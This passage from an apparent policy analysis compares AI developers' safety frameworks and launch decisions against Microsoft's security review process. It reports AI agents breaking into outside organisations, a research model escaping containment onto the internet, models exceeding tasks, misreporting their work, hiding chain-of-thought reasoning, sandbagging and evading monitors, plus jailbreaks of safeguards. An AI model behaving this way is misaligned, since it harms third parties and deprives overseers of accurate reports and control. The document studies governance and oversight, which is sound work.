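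As in a final security review, the board judged evidence that the builders had prepared. But its members came from two companies, so in principle each company could stop the other from releasing a model it distrusted. Both companies also had a reason to approve releases, because Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models. Neither company named the members in its statement or explained what would happen if they disagreed.

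It is unclear whether the board still approves launches. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new partnership terms with OpenAI that gave each company more independence. Under those terms, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most work. The panel would decide whether OpenAI had reached that milestone, not whether a model is safe to release.

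### Four frameworks compared

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules for testing and safeguarding its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests such models, proposed the idea in 2023. Twelve developers had published one by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The frameworks rely on capability thresholds much as the SDL relied on the bug bar, which rated flaws, but a threshold measures what a model can do when it works well. A model that is very good at finding holes in software needs stronger safeguards because of that skill, even if it has no defects.

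The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025). The Google DeepMind entries on safety cases, final decisions and other developers are based on the 2025 versions of its framework, which Google revised in April 2026.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
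|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must be finished before launch? | Capability tests and, above the "High" threshold, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A risk analysis, published when a significantly more capable model launches | Capability tests and, above a critical level, a safety case | Capability tests and safeguards that bring the risk down to medium or low |
| Who reviews? | A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders | Company experts, joined by outsiders in some cases | An internal governance body | Staff who prepare a recommendation |
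| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same internal body | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |
| What allows launch with a requirement unmet? | A rival's release of a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | A judgment that the benefits justify the risk, with extra approval if the case leans on what rivals do | Google said its adoption of the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones | The risk rating allows for help that people can already get from other tools |
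| Do the rules cover internal deployment? | Yes, above some thresholds | Yes, for the riskiest models | Yes, for some large-scale uses | Security rules apply before release; staff use is less clearly covered |

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, so its entries in the table may soon be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring of OpenAI's models was adding about 20 percent to the company's computing costs.

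### Who makes the final decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, but "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations". An appendix assigns the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates, who also accepts any residual risk. This makes the chief executive the risk owner and separates the people who judge a risk from the person who accepts it more clearly than the SDL did for Microsoft's products. But it gives the reviewers less power, because OpenAI can launch a model without the advisory group's approval, whereas a Microsoft team had to escalate the dispute to ship a product its advisor had refused.

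OpenAI's board is the check on the chief executive. In the first version of this arrangement, executives made decisions and the board could overrule them (The Star, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023). OpenAI then formed a Safety and Security Committee of the board (OpenAI, 2024). The committee included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it was supposed to examine, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

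OpenAI reorganized the committee later in 2024, after the committee's 90-day review of the company's safety practices. The Decoder lists four members: Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, as chair; the chief executive of the website Quora; a retired general; and a former general counsel of Sony. Altman is not among them. Senior managers brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a launch. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

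It is less clear how often decisions reach these bodies. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording leaves someone lower down to choose which cases the group sees, and NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters shows what can go wrong when people at that level choose badly.

At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "will make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and of any plans that follow from it. The officer is a staff member who carries out the policy, approves launches, decides what the rules mean and receives reports of violations. This gives one person a lot of power and resembles the overlapping roles of Microsoft's central security team. Anthropic does not explain what happens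 if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

After they approve a risk assessment, they must share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. Employees can report violations anonymously, and at least one recipient of these reports must be an executive who does not report to the officer. Reports about the officer can go to a board member. Andrew Harris had no such channel at Microsoft when the response center turned him down, but Anthropic's channel is for breaches of the policy, and Harris was complaining about a decision that broke no written rule.

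Google and Microsoft have published less about individual responsibility. A review titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section that Google added in April 2026 "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment. In Microsoft's framework, staff must argue to the responsible executives that they have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Every dangerous model therefore goes to executives, while under the SDL only disputes reached them.

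### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This was a release gate with no provision for a waiver. Anthropic kept a similar commitment when it first rewrote the policy in 2024.

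It dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026. The current version, in force since July 8, requires Anthropic to delay a model in only two situations, both of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could automate AI research itself:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then be able to argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
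- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that strong argument. It must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.

If one competitor is a month behind Anthropic and has weak safeguards, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic's lead is small and not every competitor is careful. Yet Anthropic gives a similar situation as its reason for the change. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

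The argument has some force, since one company's pause does little for the public if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next week. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. The promise now works like an exception Anthropic has granted itself in advance, which takes effect when a competitor behaves badly.

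After readers questioned the new wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Any company can choose to stop, but the original commitment was valuable because it bound Anthropic's managers when they might prefer to continue.

### Exceptions that depend on competitors

Anthropic requires more approvals when its case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the danger its own models add to what other developers' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the risk assessment, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

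If a new model could help an amateur make a known poison, and two rivals already sold models that gave the same help, the absolute danger would be high but Anthropic would add little to it. The company would have to acknowledge the high absolute risk, describe the rivals' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and list what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements come closer than anything in the other three frameworks to Microsoft's rule that more serious exceptions need more senior signatures. Their main weakness is that the two officials presumably decide for themselves whether the argument about rivals plays a "major role".

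OpenAI has a similar clause. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions OpenAI set in 2025, it must confirm that the rival has done this, find that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition because it lets outsiders dispute the claim.

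Microsoft's security reviewers also studied competitors, but for the opposite purpose. A flaw in a rival's product could mean more work for Microsoft's own team, and a product manager could not have used it to justify keeping the same flaw.

Some of this difference is justified. A flaw in Windows endangers people who use Windows, no matter what other companies sell. But withholding a model that can help someone make a weapon protects few people if three other models can do the same. This reasoning is weaker for a model that might escape its developer's control, because each additional model like that is a separate danger.

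### Changing the rule instead of waiving it

A developer that writes its own framework can also avoid breaking a requirement by changing it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it launched its first model under that standard. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. That may well be right, but under the SDL, a product team in that position would have had to ask someone else for an exception.

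Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated AI research, rewording it in April 2026 and again in July. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. Under the July wording, the second test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

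Microsoft already knew what a buffer overflow was when it wrote a rule about one, whereas Anthropic has to define an event nobody has seen. If its definition turns out to be wrong, Anthropic should change it. But Sullivan's objection to relaxing a bug bar late in a project still applies, because the commitments to delay depend on this threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, states that Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. The article also covers criticism of the race toward AI that can build itself, so that part may concern automated research.

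Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes a list of the differences. In 2024 Anthropic also reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. Microsoft's procedure would have required a request before the deadline, with a reason and an approver, whereas Anthropic reported the lapses afterwards, from its own review.

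### Models that only the company uses

*Internal deployment* is a company's use of its own model, before or without public release. The SDL originally allowed beta releases before the final review. AI developers have a stronger reason to review a model before such early use, because a model used internally may write the company's code and help train its successor. Anthropic warns that such a model could manipulate both the training of later systems and the evidence people use to judge their safety.

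The four developers' rules differ in strictness. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires strong security for any model above the High threshold while it is still in development. If the model's dangerous skill is hacking, OpenAI must also have safeguards against *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before large numbers of staff use it. The framework's strictest rule applies at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, though OpenAI decides what counts as adequate. Google extended its oversight of internal deployments in September 2025, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

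Anthropic's rule mostly requires disclosure. Once the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its next full risk report must also explain how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Staff could therefore use a model for weeks before anyone outside the company learned of the greater risks.

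OpenAI added stricter controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. By November it was dividing a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. It requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, models train without live access to the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them, so staff can find its weak points. The company also monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

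This comes closer to a release gate than the 2025 framework did, because it places a review at the point where the risk increases. An employee who lets a model work on the company's real code has already exposed the company to that risk, whether or not a customer ever uses the model.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring one before a frontier training run could continue. By November, it had added safety cases to its own process.

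The SDL mostly relied on lists of tasks and numerical targets, such as its quota of fuzzing runs. In a safety case, the developer has to show why the tests it chose are enough. For a training run, it might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, describe the barriers, and report how many hours its best attackers spent trying to get past them. A reviewer would then look for a route that nobody had tried. Microsoft's advisors would have needed to do the same to find the missing "anih" record in the cursor tests.

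Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls that each level of danger required. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. A reviewer can easily prove that a test is missing, but a manager under pressure to launch can dispute the reviewer's opinion that an argument is weak.

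### Outsiders with access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a developer and see much of what its employees see. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators and describes their access as "employee-like".

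Embedding evaluators is an attempt to keep reviewers independent while answering Lipner and Howard's objections to hiring outside consultants. As Amodei summarizes it, the commitment covers access but not the power to stop a launch, so an embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem would still have to persuade someone at the company, or tell the public if the terms of access allow it.

Anthropic's policy also requires outside reviews of its risk reports, but only in limited cases, such as when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The Trust can request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers have 30 days to comment after receiving the report, so they may finish after the company has acted. Anthropic hopes eventually to have their findings before its board reviews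 the report.

About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The review does not cover whether the company's decisions were good, so Anthropic could pass it after a bad launch, just as a Microsoft product could pass its final security review with a serious flaw.

### What European law asks of the decision

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are dangers large enough to affect the public as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it.

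The Code comes close to a release gate. A company that signs it must define measurable levels of risk in advance and allow a margin for error. The company may develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then repeat the assessment. The company still decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it must explain the result to the EU's AI Office, which can investigate.

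OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document that shares its title with Microsoft's, explains how the company meets these duties. If a model's residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy it until further safeguards reduce the risk enough. If OpenAI accepts the risk, it writes down why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. These conditions resemble the "earlier review" entry in the travel-site exception. For example, OpenAI might accept a risk because a model can work unsupervised for only a few hours, and reconsider if an update lets it work for days.

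The Code also requires signatories to divide responsibility for systemic risk among four functions. A board committee or similar body oversees the work. Executives such as the head of research are responsible for the risks their activities create. Someone outside those activities, such as a chief risk officer, monitors and supports those executives, and an internal or outside auditor checks that this arrangement works. A research head who wants to launch a model would therefore be responsible for its risk, and someone who did not run the project would question her assessment.

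"Ownership" here resembles the role a risk owner had in Microsoft's procedure for internal applications. However, OpenAI names companies and boards in its public document rather than individual owners. OpenAI Ireland is responsible for compliance in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk there. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the final decision to the chief executive. The public document is a summary, so the full version may name individuals.

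### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the law does not require anyone to find the model's risk acceptable. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it launches. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation.

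A developer that promises a sign-off and then skips it is therefore breaking the law as well as its own policy. This gives published promises much more force, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise promising less. OpenAI and Anthropic have both separated their legal compliance documents from their main frameworks. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers cases where its practices go beyond the law, and Anthropic wanted to keep its policy focused on the worst risks. As a result, some of their strictest promises are probably outside the document that California can most easily enforce, although the state also forbids developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risks.

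The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document for regulators includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that might help someone kill 200 people would clearly fall under the document for regulators but might not fall under the Preparedness Framework.

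New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state legislature first passed a version with a release gate, a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach more closely and does not appear to keep that ban, but it does require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. An auditor can find that a developer ignored its own rules, but usually only after people have begun using the model.

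### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, which on paper is more than California requires. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that skips the audit risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's disapproval.

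Amodei wrote in November that it was time to go further. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves and control the pace of the most advanced development. Anthropic has voluntarily taken some first steps of this kind, which he hopes to formalize over time.

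## Launch decisions under those rules, 2022 to 2026

Microsoft's final security review could end in a pass, a pass with exceptions, or escalation to executives. Some AI launch decisions closely resemble one of these outcomes, but others don't resemble any of them. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 also involved models that nobody had yet decided to launch.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to send any sufficiently capable model to their joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release. In 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested it on people in India through Bing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to the investigation, OpenAI advised against the test, and Microsoft went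 ahead without the board's clearance.

When The New York Times reported the claim in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later conceded that small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. It is unclear who at Microsoft approved them or what evidence they had seen. The company opened a version of Bing built on GPT-4 to the public in February 2023.

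Under the SDL, shipping without the proper sign-off was an automatic failure, and the security team reported it to executives. The SDL let teams release betas before the final review, so Microsoft could have defended the Bing release as a small trial, although the people using Bing had not volunteered to try an unfinished model. The case also shows that a joint board can do little when one partner already has the model and chooses not to wait.

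### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Claude Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tests of knowledge about such weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it did. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level of protection.

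The policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic launched the model on May 22 with the ASL-3 protections, including stronger defenses against model theft and filters that block dangerous questions about weapons. It described this as a precaution and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

This decision most resembles a pass, because Anthropic applied the stricter rule and said it had complied. But it had relaxed the part of the rule about theft by insiders eight days earlier.

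Treating an uncertain result as positive was sensible. The filters covered a narrow set of topics, so using them unnecessarily would have had little effect on most customers, while leaving them out could have helped someone build a weapon.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical threshold during development as well as before release. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

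OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level of ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it was sure the model had reached that level.

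By September 1, OpenAI was sure. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate expert-led tests, it broke through the defenses of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

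OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra's training therefore failed to stop about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on separate filters and account monitoring.

The evidence on whether Astra would attack something on its own initiative was mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But in another simulation, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. These were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims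 through software they already trust. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent.

Both results can be correct, since a model may misbehave when given one kind of opportunity but not another. OpenAI had based its test on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, so it was checking for a kind of misbehavior it already knew about.

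Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI checks a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could control what it wrote there better than its predecessor could, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes committed sabotage without being caught. OpenAI said it had mostly seen this when it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety rules less often overall. This defense is reasonable, but OpenAI's evidence of good behavior came partly from tests in which a model could hide what it was doing.

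OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard its framework sets. It began releasing Astra to selected organizations on September 3, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers received the most powerful hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

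This looks like a pass earned by making the changes the product team's advisor required. It also resembles shipping the hospital records program without its scan reader, because most customers received the product without its most dangerous part. OpenAI did not describe any requirement as unmet. The reduced ability to monitor Astra would be a natural candidate for an exception, but OpenAI treated it as a finding to investigate.

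### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It is harder to say which rule applied, because the model's problems concerned everyday obedience and honesty more than the catastrophic risks the Preparedness Framework covers. OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework and that it now required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training, but it did not specify the evidence needed to pass.

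In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task without checking with the user, and it did not always report its actions accurately. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, says the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

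Part of the trouble came from improving models' persistence. Mint reports that OpenAI had tried to stop models from giving up when a task became difficult, and had to weigh this persistence against the danger of unauthorized action. For example, if a user asks a model to update a spreadsheet and the file is locked, a persistent model may look for another way in, even if the owner locked the file on purpose.

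OpenAI announced its decision to scrap the release of a new model on September 28, the day before its annual developer conference, when it would most have wanted a new flagship. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain saying the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Customers kept the older GPT-6 Astra.

This case comes closer than the others to an advisor refusing to sign. The product did not ship, and its makers had to improve it before trying again. There is no public sign that anyone appealed the decision to senior executives, so there may not have been a dispute.

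OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, together with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that this was days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Both models reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI publicly released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI.

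Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used recently published browser flaws to run its own instructions in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. None of the models could break into a fully protected target in tests by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI tightened its limits on hacking requests and conceded that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

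The new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave obstacles they had met out of reports on their work. They were also worse at resisting attempts to get around their rules in early tests. OpenAI responded to the weaker resistance by adjusting what the models refuse, and said it was investigating the omissions.

In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work to users. In November, it released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of the same behavior. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, and omitting an obstacle is less serious than falsely claiming to have finished a job. But because OpenAI had published no pass mark, outsiders could not tell whether the model had improved enough or the company had become more willing to accept the fault. This launch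 resembles a pass with exceptions, with a known shortfall left to be fixed later.

The blogger Zvi is less forgiving in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He credits OpenAI with reporting the problems plainly but argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean the company is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. This is a serious objection to relying on such scores, although it does not show how the model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

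### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with strong safeguards against hacking requests, and withdrew it three days later on government orders. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners for defensive work.

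Anthropic's policy required the company to judge for itself whether it had assessed and reduced the risks well enough. Before the launch, the American government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

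Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official as saying that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The order relied on export controls, which normally restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone.

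Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argues that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe launches, but says this should be done under a law with clear procedures and a technical basis.

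Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account of the jailbreak than the first statement, which described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. The later account adds that, in one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration.

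If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, and recalling the model was a very heavy response. But Anthropic is the main source for these tests, and it was losing business while Fable 5 was off sale. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding would be more persuasive if it came from the center itself.

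Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. On June 26 the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after Anthropic had shut it off.

No outcome of the final security review fits this case, which is closer to Microsoft's work after release, when someone reported a flaw and the company prepared a repair. Microsoft took three months to fix the animated cursor flaw while customers went on using Windows. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls or rents, so it could remove Fable 5 from every customer at once. This makes mistakes easier to contain, but it also lets a single order, justified or not, stop the work of everyone who depends on the model.

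Afterwards, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for jailbreaks. The draft scores each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
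- how easily someone could discover it.

The scale would give developers and officials a common way to decide how urgently to respond, which nobody had in June. But it resembles DREAD, the scoring method that Microsoft replaced with the bug bar. Researchers at Amazon and Anthropic might well have disagreed about Fable 5 on the first of these points alone.

### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI was not deciding whether to launch anything, so a pre-release review would not have applied.

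OpenAI's safeguards for customers were stronger than those in the test. In *Path to Astra*, the company says its later tests suggest that the protections on its released products would have prevented the break-in. Its monitoring of internal work had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The hacking test needed the stronger safeguards, because a model taking such a test is trying to break into something.

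OpenAI then stopped several kinds of work. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's August and September posts and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. *Reinforcement learning* is training in which a model tries a task repeatedly and receives rewards for success.

| Start of pause | Work OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
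| After the July break-in | Research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | One by one, as staff judged each safe |
| After the July break-in | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| By August 18 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 28 |
| August 7 | Internal work on Astra that fell short of the new security controls | As each piece of work met them |
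| September 20 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | October 1 |

Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. Under a new rule for the most serious alarms, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

The September pause followed an incident in a training run on September 20, when a research model that was supposed to work offline used a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. If staff rated the alarm in the most serious category, they missed their own deadline by about two hours. They may have rated it lower, but a model escaping onto the internet so soon after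 the Hugging Face attack should have ranked among the most serious alarms.

OpenAI used the pause to run escape tests on its research systems. The agents got out by several routes, some of which used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these and resumed work on October 1 without internet access. It said that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

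The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety organization, found other weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them in October that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, the company had also notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

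Anthropic had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that Anthropic was still insisting in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

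The nearest equivalent at Microsoft is the rule that allowed beta releases before the final review. But a Microsoft beta could harm only the people who installed it, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

### Who signed, and what they excused

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or his delegate should have made the final decision to release GPT-6 Astra. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* names that person, gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, or states whether OpenAI's leaders accepted all of the group's advice. Both use "we" throughout, so a reader cannot tell the people who judged the risk from the person who accepted it.

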